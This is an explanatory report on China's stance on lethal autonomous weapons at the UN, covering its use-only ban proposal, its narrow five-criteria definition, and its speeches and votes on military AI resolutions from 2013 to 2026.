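# China's position on lethal autonomous weapons in the UN First Committee

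## The two UN forums, and what China said before 2018

Since 2018 China has supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing or producing them. It describes these weapons so narrowly that few real systems may fit. It abstained on the UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025. It wants any binding rules to come from a different forum in Geneva, where every decision needs consensus.

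### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross describes an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Selecting covers searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and attacking covers any use of force against it. A person may switch the weapon on and send it to a particular place, but no person chooses the individual target.

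Weapons that fit that description are already in service. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems at the First and Second U.N. GGE Meetings* (Evans, 2018) cites a 2014 Red Cross report that included fixed guns and defensive systems on ships and on land. Many governments have something more advanced in mind. Delegations at UN talks in April 2016 generally agreed that lethal autonomous weapons did not exist yet, according to Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), an account by a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs.

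States have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), the term used in the UN talks. In 2018, some delegations thought a working definition was essential, while others saw no reason to delay the work for lack of one, according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). Depending on the definition, a ban could cover guns already mounted on warships or no weapon that any army owns.

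### Majority in New York, consensus in Geneva

The First Committee is the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security, and all UN member states sit on it. It meets in New York each October and November to hear speeches and vote on draft resolutions, which then go to the full Assembly for a second vote. Each vote needs only a majority. The resolutions are not binding, but they can request reports, set up meetings and occasionally lead to a treaty.

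The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty concluded in Geneva in 1980 and in force since 1983. It restricts weapons that cause needless suffering to soldiers or strike civilians indiscriminately. The convention provides a general framework, and its protocols contain the rules on particular weapons. Each protocol binds the states that accept it. There are five so far, on undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. The parties can add protocols for new weapons, but only if none of them objects.

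The CCW held informal expert meetings on LAWS in 2014, 2015 and 2016. In December 2016 its parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met from 13 to 17 November 2017. Delegations from more than eighty countries came to the first sessions. Under its mandate, the GGE works and reports by consensus. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and the GGE worked on elements of a possible instrument through 2025 and into the CCW's Review Conference of 2026, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* recounts.

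A state that wants to block an outcome has more power in the CCW than in the First Committee. In the CCW a single objection can keep a negotiation from starting, and Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020) criticizes this rule for often producing lowest-common-denominator decisions. In the First Committee the same state can vote no, abstain or explain its position, but the resolution can still pass. A treaty that grew out of such a resolution would not bind a state that didn't join, but that state would lose its power to block the text and would face a norm written by others. This is why the former disarmament chief predicted, in the Carnegie Council account, that governments opposed to a treaty on LAWS would resist any move to the General Assembly. They had recently seen a majority of states negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons, in 2017.

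One reason China gives for preferring consensus is that only consensus can secure universal support and effective implementation. Its representative made this argument on 2 April 2013, when China abstained in the General Assembly vote that adopted the Arms Trade Treaty, and objected to "pushing through a multilateral arms control treaty at the General Assembly". *China* (2014), the country report in the *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law*, reprints that explanation next to a First Committee speech of 29 October 2013, in which Wu Jianjian of the Chinese delegation said that China had "no substantive difficulties" with the treaty's content. China therefore abstained because of how the treaty was adopted. The argument for consensus has some force, since an arms treaty does less without the main military powers, but requiring consensus also gives each of those powers, including China,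 a veto.

China has kept to this preference on autonomous weapons. It made its 2018 call for a ban on use at the GGE in Geneva, not in the First Committee. Its First Committee speeches mostly restate, and sometimes adjust, positions set out at greater length in its papers for the Geneva meetings. In October 2025, the Chinese delegation told the First Committee that the CCW was the most appropriate forum and that a binding instrument could follow "when the conditions are mature" (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons*, 2025). A Geneva paper from the next month, China (2025), takes the same position on the CCW.

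### First statements, 2013 to 2016

The Human Rights Council, also in Geneva, discussed the subject in May 2013. China supported starting multilateral talks and called the matter "highly complex", according to Human Rights Watch. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a ban, counted sixteen states that raised autonomous weapons in the First Committee that autumn. Its list in *More states speak out at UN* (2013) does not include China, though the campaign warned that it had not found every speech online.

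Ambassador Wu Haitao went into more detail on 14 November 2013, at the annual meeting of CCW parties. Wu noted growing international concern about the humanitarian side of unmanned military platforms, including "lethal 'autonomous robots'", and said China was open to discussing them within the CCW. But Wu first wanted in-depth study of the definition, the scope and the application of existing law, to "gradually build consensus". China's insistence on the CCW and on settling definitions first dates back at least to this statement.

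China said less in the First Committee. On 9 October 2015, its delegation warned in general terms about military uses of new technology and urged states to "abandon the practice of pursuing absolute military advantage" and to check an arms race in high-tech fields. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Concern & support at First Committee* (2015) lists this statement among those on autonomous weapons, although the extract it prints does not mention them.

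On 26 October 2015, China told the First Committee that it was concerned about lethal autonomous weapons and that international law should apply, according to notes taken by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors UN meetings. The UN's *Worrying Trends on 'Conventional Weapons Horizon', Speaker Tells First Committee* summarizes Sun Lei's speech for China that day but does not mention the subject. In that summary, Sun praised the CCW's "irreplaceable role" and asked for a balance between humanitarian concerns and each nation's legitimate military security needs. China's remark on autonomous weapons was probably brief, since the UN summary left it out.

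At the CCW expert meeting in April 2016, China and Russia mostly reacted to other states' proposals and gave no position of their own, according to the Carnegie Council account. On 10 October 2016, Wang Qun, head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, gave China's general speech to the First Committee (Wang (2016), *Statement by Ambassador WANG Qun, Director-General of the Arms Control Department*). Wang asked for new rules on cyberspace and outer space but did not mention autonomous weapons. Wang opposed setting up "new kitchens" outside the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiates disarmament treaties, which also works by consensus.

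Later that month, in the First Committee's debate on conventional weapons, a Chinese delegate supported in-depth discussion of the humanitarian problems that autonomous weapons cause. The delegate wanted this discussion to happen "under appropriate frameworks", in the wording of the United Nations' *With Armed Robots, Drones, New Weapons on Horizon, States Must Fill Gaps*. Ireland and France made a more specific request in the same debate, asking for the CCW's coming Review Conference to set up a group of governmental experts.

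### The December 2016 position paper

China laid out its views for that conference in its *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016), dated 12 December. The paper is short but much fuller than anything China had said in New York.

China put definition first, calling it "the precondition and basis" for discussing everything else. It wanted states to work out how to measure levels of autonomy, how to distinguish automation, autonomy and remote control, and what role the human plays. It asked for a strict definition of the human role and rejected "human judgement" and "meaningful human control" as vague. Both phrases were prominent in the talks. The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", and meaningful human control had come up throughout the April meeting. China did not offer its own definition in their place.

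China accepted that the Geneva Conventions and the rest of international humanitarian law should in principle govern the use of LAWS, but it doubted that the weapons could comply. It questioned whether they could tell soldiers from civilians, and it considered them incapable of judging proportionality, which means weighing harm to civilians against military gain. It also thought it would be difficult to hold anyone accountable for their use. Many states pointed to national weapons reviews, in which a government checks the legality of a new weapon before fielding it. China thought these reviews useful but insufficient, because they vary from state to state and their findings are not binding. It therefore backed a new binding protocol, confined to "issues related to the use of LAWS", and named the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers as the model.

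Later in the document, China warned that "the development and use of LAWS" would lower the threshold and the cost of war, making wars easier to start and more frequent. A protocol on use would not address the concern about development. China also observed that LAWS are especially suited to dangerous missions amid nuclear, biological or chemical threats, which gives armies a reason to want them. For the time being, it asked states only to use LAWS cautiously and to prevent indiscriminate use against civilians, which humanitarian law already forbids.

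Supporting a protocol also committed China to little in the near term. If states must first agree on a definition, and any one of them can block it, negotiations may not start for a long time.

### What the blinding laser protocol prohibits

The CCW parties agreed the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons in October 1995, before such weapons were in wide use. It entered into force in 1998, and China accepted it that year. Its first article prohibits the use of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, or to an eye behind ordinary corrective lenses. This applies whether blinding is the weapon's only combat function or one of several. The article also forbids parties to transfer such weapons to any state or non-state group. The protocol does not ban developing, producing or stockpiling them.

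The precedent therefore supports what China asked for, because it separates use from development. It would also support a ban on transfers, which China's paper does not mention. It is also a precedent for defining a banned category narrowly, since lasers that armies use for other purposes, including against optical equipment, remain lawful even if they incidentally blind someone, provided the user has taken all feasible precautions.

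A Washington Free Beacon article on Chinese laser weapons quotes a photo report on lasers whose main purpose was to blind targets at short range or damage night-vision equipment. It also quotes a US State Department official who was concerned that the lasers appeared to violate the CCW. Possession alone would not violate it, since the protocol covers only use and transfer.

China had other models to choose from, such as the 1997 Ottawa Convention on anti-personnel mines, which prohibits production and stockpiling as well as use and transfer. China endorses that treaty's aims but has not joined it, citing "legitimate national defense necessities" in a December 2013 statement reprinted in the *China* report.

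Campaigners for a full ban also cite the laser protocol, but for a different reason. In 2013 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots told the First Committee that the protocol showed states could ban a weapon "before it was ever developed or used". This counters some governments' objection that a ban is premature because the weapons do not exist yet. It does not address how much a ban should cover, and on that question the protocol's text is closer to China's position than to the campaign's.

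### The first GGE meeting, November 2017

When the GGE met in November 2017, China repeated its view that national weapons reviews had advantages but that multilateral work was necessary. Finland, Israel, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States argued that reviews were the best way to deal with LAWS.

Evans also lists China, with Algeria and Egypt, among the states that supported prohibiting development as well as use. That position would have gone well beyond the previous year's paper, and the listing is probably a mistake. Evans counts twenty-two countries that had called for a ban by 16 November 2017. China was evidently not one of them, because the campaign's list grew to twenty-six in April 2018 by adding Austria, China, Colombia and Djibouti. The campaign added China because of a statement it made at the GGE on 13 April 2018, and described the ban China supported as "limited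 to use only" (quoted in Kania (2018), *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*).

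## 2018 to 2022: a ban on use, and a narrow definition

### The week of 9 to 13 April 2018

Eighty-four countries sent delegations to the GGE's second meeting, in Geneva from 9 to 13 April 2018. The chair, Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India, had asked for papers in advance, and China was one of five states that submitted their own. Delegates took no formal decisions that week. They spent three sessions on how to characterise LAWS, three on human-machine interaction, and Friday on the way ahead, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' account of the meeting, *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018).

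In December 2016 China had backed a binding protocol on the use of LAWS. Its new paper, published only days before the Friday session, did not repeat that support. China instead asked for "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms", as Kania reports, and warned against prejudging the outcome in ways that might impede AI development.

On 13 April, the Chinese delegation told the meeting that it wanted to negotiate and conclude a new CCW protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. When campaigners asked how far the ban would go, the delegation said China supported a ban on use, but not on development or production. The campaign reported both the call and the reply the same day in a statement on the Human Rights Watch website.

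China left the protocol out of its written position, then within days brought it back in a different form in a speech. A ban on use is stricter than the rules China had wanted in 2016, but this one covered only "fully autonomous" weapons, and China's paper had just described LAWS very narrowly.

China's call helped raise the campaign's count of ban supporters from 22 to 26, and China was the only permanent member of the UN Security Council on the list. The other four (France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and Israel rejected any move to negotiate new law.

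The campaign was generous in counting China as a supporter of a ban. It wanted states to prevent the development, production and use of every weapon that selects and attacks targets without meaningful human control. China's ban would cover only use, and far fewer weapons. In its country list, the campaign put an asterisk next to China's name and explained the first difference in a note, but did not mention the second.

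### The five characteristics

China's April 2018 paper gave LAWS five characteristics, which Kania sets out:

1. Lethality: the weapon carries a large enough payload to kill.
2. Autonomy: no human intervenes in or controls the weapon during "the entire process of executing a task".
3. Impossibility of termination: once someone has started the weapon, nobody can stop it.
4. Indiscriminate effect: the weapon kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
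5. Evolution: the weapon learns from its environment and expands its functions and capabilities "in a way exceeding human expectations".

Any armed system meets the first criterion, lethality. The second, autonomy, is stricter than the Red Cross description, which requires only that no person selects and attacks the individual target. China's wording excludes any weapon over which a person exercises some control at any stage of the task.

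The third and fourth describe a weapon that few commanders would want, because it could not be recalled if the situation changed and might attack their own troops. Humanitarian law forbids weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, so a ban on this class would mostly cover weapons that are already illegal. The fifth is vague, because engineers, commanders and operators may expect different things from the same software.

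According to Wareham, the chair's summary of the week grouped other delegations' views into four approaches. One focused on which functions and decisions people hand over to machines, rather than on levels of autonomy or other technical characteristics. The campaign's proposal took this approach, concentrating on what it called the critical functions of identifying, selecting and applying force to targets. China's list instead describes the machine, and two of its five items are characteristics that a competent weapons designer would try to avoid.

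The Chinese military has used a much broader concept. Kania quotes its 2011 dictionary of military terms, which defines an artificially intelligent weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. A weapon that can distinguish enemy targets lacks the fourth characteristic in China's UN paper, so the diplomats' definition leaves it out. Kania says the dictionary is old and Chinese military thinking has moved on since.

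### Unacceptable and acceptable weapons

China revised the scheme in its July 2022 *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The five characteristics are nearly the same as in 2018. The main change is that they describe "unacceptable autonomous weapons systems", a class that states should prohibit, rather than LAWS as a whole.

"Acceptable" systems may have a high degree of autonomy but are always under human control. People can suspend them at any time, and they comply with the humanitarian law principles of distinction between soldiers and civilians, proportionality, and precaution in attack. China wants states to regulate these weapons through measures that each chooses for itself. It suggests training developers and users, maintaining human-machine interaction throughout the weapon's life cycle, and exchanging case studies. It also suggests that states prioritize work on ethical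 norms, which would not be binding and would be quicker to agree on than a treaty.

China also returned to supporting a legal instrument, again modelled on the blinding laser protocol. It wrote of prohibiting unacceptable systems but did not say whether the prohibition would cover development. The laser protocol does not ban development, and on research China asked only for more "self-restraint", so its answer of April 2018 probably still held.

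China's proposed ban covers only weapons that meet all five criteria, since it proposes a legal instrument for systems "with all of the five characteristics". The preceding paragraph is more ambiguous. There, China writes that the characteristics of unacceptable weapons "should include but not limited to" the five. This could mean that a weapon might be unacceptable for some other reason, or that it must have at least these five characteristics and perhaps more, which would make the class even smaller. The Lieber Institute also reads the proposal as requiring all five, and found the threshold unchanged in China's contributions through the GGE's 2025 sessions.

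The 2022 split lets China accept a broad definition of LAWS without accepting a broad ban, because China can still hold that most LAWS are acceptable. The GGE, which works by consensus and includes China, provisionally agreed on such a definition in its 18 December *Rolling text* (2025), though no part of the text is final until the whole text is agreed. The definition covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. They need not be unstoppable, indiscriminate or able to evolve. Under its 2018 scheme, China would have had to give up four years of argument about what LAWS are to agree to this definition.

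### Three weapons put to the test

Three systems can serve as examples. The first is a warship gun that, in automatic mode, finds, tracks and fires at incoming missiles by itself. *What are LAWS?*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists missile defence systems among existing weapons with autonomous functions. The second is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area, searches for a target and dives into it with an explosive charge. In this example, the operator can call it off. The third is a swarm of armed drones that has lost contact with its operators because of jamming and keeps attacking the type of target they set before launch.

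| China's criterion | Missile-defence gun in automatic mode | Loitering munition that an operator can call off | Drone swarm cut off from its operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Met | Met | Met |
| No human control during the whole task | Not met, if supervision counts as control | Not met, if supervision counts as control | Unclear: people had control until the link failed |
| No way to terminate | Not met: the crew can switch it off | Not met: the operator can call it off | Met while the link is down |
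| Kills regardless of target | Not met: it fires at incoming missiles | Not met: it searches for a set type of target | Not met: it searches for a set type of target |
| Evolves beyond expectations | Not met: its rules are fixed | Not met, unless it learns in flight | Not met, unless it learns in flight |
| Covered by the ban? | No | No | No |

The off switch excludes the gun from China's definition, which covers only weapons that nobody can stop. The gun is excluded even though an incoming missile may leave the crew only seconds to decide whether to use the switch. It is reasonable to leave this gun out of a ban, because it defends a ship against objects that usually have nobody on board. China also wants the GGE to treat defensive and anti-equipment weapons separately. But an off switch would also exclude a weapon aimed at people.

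The loitering munition falls outside the ban because its operator can call it off. If it also complies with humanitarian law, it fits China's category of acceptable weapons. Even without the recall function, it would fall outside the ban, because it would still search for a particular type of target and would not learn in flight.

The swarm is the hardest case to classify. Nobody controls it any longer or can stop it, and only the fourth and fifth criteria clearly keep it out of China's unacceptable class. Even a swarm that often mistook buses for military trucks might not meet the fourth, since it would be killing by mistake rather than regardless of target. Yet the swarm does not fit the acceptable class either, because people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. The 2022 paper has no rule for a weapon that falls between the two classes. This gap matters in practice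 because jamming is common in war and is one of the main reasons for giving drones more autonomy.

### The criticism that the position costs China nothing

In April 2018, Kania described China's position as one of "strategic ambiguity" and said it seemed to prefer keeping its options open. On the day China called for the ban, its air force released details of a contest to evaluate fully autonomous drone swarms. Kania argued that banning only weapons with all five characteristics could be merely symbolic and could implicitly legitimise autonomous weapons that lack one of them. China could keep developing such weapons while siding rhetorically with the states that want a ban. Kania also said China may have wanted to pressure the United States and other democracies, where public opinion has more influence on these questions.

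*Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (Qiao-Franco and Bode, 2023) also found that China supports a legal ban while promoting a narrow understanding of what it would cover. It attributes this to competing practices in the economy, science and technology, defence and diplomacy, which pull China's position in different directions. If this is right, China's wording may reflect no single plan rather than deliberate ambiguity, though the practical effect on a treaty would be the same.

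By 2026 the Lieber Institute was calling the stance "an undeniably comfortable one with little risk". It also argued that a weapon outside China's banned class might still fail to tell civilians from soldiers in a crowded area, and that if a person had only loosely supervised it, a court would find it harder to decide who was responsible. China says such a weapon must comply with humanitarian law to be acceptable, but each state would judge this for itself, and China publishes very little about how it reviews new weapons.

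There is plenty of evidence that China is developing weapons with more autonomy. RAND (2026), a US research organisation, describes AI as central to "intelligentization", Xi Jinping's priority of bringing AI into military operations and strategy. The FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, says the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military also points to growing efforts to put AI into unmanned systems.

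The most specific example is Atlas, a drone swarm system that the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) demonstrated in March 2026. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design III* (2026) reports that one operator directed up to 96 fixed-wing drones. The developers claim that the drones can autonomously distinguish targets, divide up tasks, adjust formation and carry out precision strikes. China is also testing the GJ-11, a stealth drone meant to fly alongside crewed aircraft with a high degree of autonomy.

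In September 2026, a CETC institute assessed the state of Chinese drone swarms in an article summarised in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026). The institute reported that swarms of identical drones can recover on their own from combat losses, electromagnetic interference and disrupted communications, and that they can also screen targets and see through camouflage. It counts "autonomous learning and evolution" among the five core capabilities of an effective swarm, but says that fully autonomous evolution during operation is still out of reach.

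China's diplomats therefore list evolution as one characteristic of an unacceptable weapon, while a state arms company treats a form of it as a goal. The two positions don't formally conflict. The diplomats mean evolution beyond human expectations, and the ban would cover a swarm only if it also had the other four characteristics. Better target recognition would make a swarm less likely to have the fourth. So China could carry out CETC's whole programme and still support its own proposed treaty.

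In a study quoted by The Washington Times (2025), John Chen and Emilie B. Stewart found no public evidence that any of the Chinese swarm prototypes they examined had become fully operational with regular units. Experts told Euronews in *AI is the key to global power status* (2026) that the true extent of China's military AI remains unclear despite its public displays. Manufacturers use demonstrations to influence buyers and rivals, so these may not reflect what the systems can do. According to *Compliance by Design III*, the armed drones that China has exported so far are not fully autonomous.

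The Chinese military also has its own reasons to keep people in control. Kania pointed out that its command is centralised and reluctant to give even human officers much independence, so it would probably not want machines that act unpredictably. But DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that writers in the military's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, argued in November 2026 that drone warfare moves too fast for China's chain of command. US analysts doubted that the Communist Party would let frontline officers decide more for themselves. If it does not, commanders could gain speed by automating more of the process, but the party would then have to trust software with decisions it does not trust officers to make.

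The narrow definition does more than the use-only ban to limit what China would have to give up. If hardly any weapon meets all five criteria, it makes little difference whether the ban covers development. With a broader definition, even a ban on use alone would restrict China heavily, because it could build autonomous swarms but could not lawfully send them into battle. However, because only use would be banned, a state could still keep a stockpile ready and start using it as soon as it decided to break or leave the treaty.

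### The case for China's approach

China's main argument is that the technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. In the 2022 paper, China warned that general prohibitions could weaken countries' legitimate defences and even their right to use the technology peacefully. Drone swarms are a fair example of dual-use technology. Liang reports that Chinese meteorologists used one in July 2026 to observe a typhoon throughout its landfall, and much of the software for coordinating the drones could presumably also be used in an attack.

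This is a good reason not to ban swarm technology. It is a weaker reason to define the banned weapons so narrowly, since a ban on using certain weapons would not affect weather research. It also does not rule out a ban on developing weapons. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits developing and producing chemical weapons while allowing the same chemicals for peaceful purposes. But software is harder to inspect than a chemical plant, and the difference between a supervised and an autonomous drone may be only a software setting. China's policy of military-civil fusion makes civilian and military work even harder to separate, because it deliberately connects civilian research with arms production.

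China also argues that a narrow definition makes agreement more likely. In 2022 it said that the broader the discussion becomes, the more disagreements appear and the harder it is to reach any outcome. This is plausible in a forum where one state can block a treaty. A ban on weapons nobody wants could also be a first step, which states could extend later. But in 2018 the main opponents, including the United States and Russia, rejected any new treaty despite the narrow definition, and no protocol has followed. The GGE's provisional agreement of 2025 also suggests that states can agree on a broad description of LAWS, although they have found it much harder to agree on which of them to prohibit.

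Chinese delegates dispute that their definition is narrow. They told Qiao-Franco and Bode that rapid advances could soon lead to weapons with no human oversight, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. The forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes the passage. If they are right, an early ban would stop a dangerous kind of weapon before any army depended on it. But the delegates' answer addresses only the second criterion. A weapon could operate with no human oversight and still fall outside the ban if it attacked only certain targets or did not evolve.

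The use-only limit has better support. Besides the blinding laser protocol, its precedents include the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their production or possession. Many states kept stockpiles and reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Treaties of 1972 and 1993 prohibited development and production too. This history helps China's case that a ban on use can be worth having by itself, but it also helps the campaigners, because states eventually decided that the 1925 ban was not enough. Unlike China's proposal, the 1925 protocol applied to weapons that armies had already used on a large scale.

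## 2021 to 2026: statements and votes on military AI

The ban that China proposed in 2022 would cover only certain weapons. It would leave almost all military AI to other rules, including systems that sort intelligence, plan supplies and recommend targets. China set out its views on these wider uses in December 2021, and its First Committee speeches have drawn on them since.

### The December 2021 position paper

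Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, presented a position paper on regulating military applications of AI at the CCW's review conference in Geneva and asked countries, "especially great powers", to show restraint in developing AI weapons. China opposed using AI "to seek absolute military superiority" or to undermine other countries' sovereignty and territorial security, according to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*. China asked states to follow humanitarian law and ethical norms, reduce collateral casualties and do more to keep military AI from spreading. It also wanted humans to remain ultimately liable for what these systems do.

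Li said the world needed rules to stop AI from becoming a tool of war or hegemony, but the paper set no limits on numbers or capabilities and proposed no inspections. Humanitarian law already binds every state, and each government would judge for itself whether it was showing restraint.

Li's complaint about "absolute military superiority" applied an older Chinese criticism to military AI. On 13 October 2021, two months before Li spoke, the Chinese Delegation (2021) told the First Committee that the United States was pursuing "absolute military advantage". The delegation was talking about nuclear forces, alliances and missile defence, and did not mention military AI. Li named no country, but anyone who had heard the October speech could guess that China meant the United States.

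### First Committee speeches, 2024 and 2025

In 2023 Xi Jinping proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of general principles that Chinese diplomats have cited ever since. In October 2024 Sun Xiaobo, who heads the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, asked countries to develop and apply military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner" and to keep making it more secure, reliable and manageable (*Statement by Mr. Sun Xiaobo*, 2024). He wanted states to negotiate a legally binding instrument on outer space, but asked only for frameworks and norms "based on broad consensus" on military AI.

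Ambassador Shen Jian was more pointed later that month. In *Statement by Ambassador Shen Jian at the Thematic Debate* (Shen, 2024), he referred the committee to the 2021 paper and said China "opposes attempts of forming exclusive groups and creating technological barriers". "Exclusive groups" probably refers to arrangements such as the declaration on responsible military AI that the United States launched in 2023, which China had not joined, while "technological barriers" refers to trade.

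A year later, Sun (2025), in *Statement at the General Debate by Mr. SUN Xiaobo*, called the lack of rules for new technologies "increasingly acute" and wanted the UN to be the main platform for talks on military AI. He also warned against "discriminatory and exclusive standards" and overstretching the concept of national security. Shen (2025), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian at the Thematic Debate*, mostly repeated the 2021 paper's reasons for regulation: to build trust, keep strategic stability, prevent an arms race and ease humanitarian concerns.

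China made its most specific remarks that autumn in the debate on conventional weapons. The delegation asked countries to show restraint in developing AI weapons, prevent "indiscriminate killing and injuring" and keep military AI "safe, reliable and controllable", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's published text. Li had asked for restraint from great powers above all. The 2025 request applied to every country, so it was less accusatory and placed less of a special duty on China.

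### The four principles of October 2026

On 8 October 2026, Sun gave the First Committee four principles for military AI: human control, responsible use, differentiated regulation and inclusive consultation. Sun also said that countries should not use AI to seek "absolute military superiority" and should avoid an AI arms race, as China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026) reports. When Sun and Shen spoke about military AI in 2024 and 2025, they did not mention human control of weapons or use the superiority phrase. They talked instead about "human-centered" AI, a very vague term.

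Human control is the most demanding of the four. Sun said that humans must bear ultimate responsibility and that "relevant weapons systems must remain under human control". If "relevant" means every weapon that uses AI, China has accepted a far wider duty than its proposed ban would impose, and letting a jammed drone swarm keep attacking would be hard to defend. If it means only some weapons, the scope of the duty is unclear because nobody has specified which ones. In 2016 China rejected "meaningful human control" as too vague, but "human control" is no more exact.

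Responsible use adds little to China's existing obligations under humanitarian law, which apply whatever technology its forces use.

Differentiated regulation presumably means stricter rules for more dangerous uses, as in China's 2022 division between unacceptable and acceptable weapons. It commits China to accepting that some uses need firm rules, but it also lets China argue that any particular system belongs in the lightly regulated group. There is a good case for the principle, since software that schedules truck repairs does not need the same controls as software that picks targets, but the dispute will be over who classifies the systems.

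China's promise of inclusive consultation commits it to a process open to every state and rules out standards that a few allies write for everyone else. China can keep this promise easily because it has more support at the UN, from developing countries, than it would have in a group led by the United States.

The superiority phrase is aimed mainly at the United States, which Sun accused by name in the same speech of pursuing "absolute strategic superiority" through nuclear sharing and extended deterrence, the promise to defend allies with nuclear weapons. But the principle also applies to China, which is a great power and has AI at the center of Xi's plans for its armed forces. Because there is no agreed measure of superiority, the two countries could race each other while both claiming to comply, China by saying it is catching up and the United States by saying it is only staying ahead of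 a rival.

### Access to technology

China has its own First Committee resolution, "Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses in the Context of International Security". The General Assembly adopted it in 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2026. When China announced the first version, it said the resolution was meant to protect every country's right to peaceful uses of "materials, equipment and technology". China wanted a better balance between that right and the rules against the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It did not mention AI in the announcement.

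China has since moved AI to the front of its argument for its resolution on the peaceful use of science and technology. After the First Committee approved the latest version at the end of October 2026, a foreign ministry spokeswoman said that the resolution urged states to avoid restrictions that conflict with their international obligations, according to Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026). The Assembly adopted it on 4 December, Beijing time. In *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*, written for the state news agency Xinhua, 万 and 曹 (2026) report that another spokesman, Guo Jiakun, began with the rapid development of AI and the widening technology gap between rich and poor countries. He then criticised the abuse of export controls and the building of a technology "iron curtain". Guo said that the resolution had passed by a large margin, but gave no figures.

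China's criticism is again aimed mainly at the United States, which restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. In 2024 Sun complained about countries "building a small yard with high fences", a phrase US officials had used for strict controls on a few key technologies. In 2025 Shen said the resolution urged "relevant countries to lift undue export control measures".

When Chinese diplomats ask for a balance between security and development, they are asking for rules on how armies use AI and for fewer limits on who can buy the technology behind it. Many developing countries have their own reasons to want fewer limits, since they had no part in the US-Chinese rivalry and controls can put useful civilian technology out of their reach.

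The legal argument is weaker. Shen called peaceful use an inalienable right and cited the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. Those treaties protect peaceful work in their own fields, and no comparable treaty covers AI. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons have a right to nuclear energy, but they must also let international inspectors check that they are not diverting material to bombs. China claims a similar right for AI without offering similar inspections. The main US reason for the controls therefore still applies, because the chips that train a medical model can also train a military one, and a buyer's promise of peaceful use is hard to check.

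### Votes on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea brought a resolution on AI in the military domain to the First Committee in 2024, and China voted for it. They introduced a new version in 2025, which the General Assembly adopted by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it.

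The committee had approved the text on 6 November 2025, by 163 to 5 with 5 abstentions, after separate votes on fourteen of its paragraphs. China voted for all fourteen, according to the United Nations record. The tenth operative paragraph was the most contested and passed by 143 to 4 with 7 abstentions. China did not co-sponsor the resolution, although France and the United Kingdom did.

The committee also voted that autumn on a Mexican draft about AI in nuclear weapons command systems. The table shows how the five permanent members of the Security Council voted on both texts in the committee.

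| State | Military AI: fourteen separate votes | Military AI: whole text | AI in nuclear command: whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 14 for | For | Abstained |
| France | 14 for | For | Against |
| Russia | 8 against, 6 abstentions | Against | Against |
| United Kingdom | 14 for | For | Against |
| United States | 1 for, 8 against, 5 abstentions | Against | Against |

The United States had supported the 2024 version. It changed sides because, it said, the text risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The American reversal made China's vote look more cooperative than it had a year earlier, though China had not changed its position.

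China supports the text, which does not require any state to give up a weapon, accept a definition or start negotiating a treaty. It encourages states to address the opportunities and risks of military AI, and it set up three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, which the UN's disarmament office was to summarise for the next Assembly session. China has asked since 2024 for a discussion of this kind, held inside the UN and open to every state. In the same session, China abstained on the resolution on autonomous weapons, which goes further by pointing towards negotiations.

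### AI in nuclear command

Mexico's draft dealt with AI in the systems that warn leaders of a nuclear attack and carry their orders to nuclear forces. The committee approved it on 31 October 2025 by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. China abstained on the whole text and on both paragraphs that were voted on separately. India, Pakistan, Japan, South Korea and most members of NATO also abstained on the whole text. In December the Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions, and China did not vote against it.

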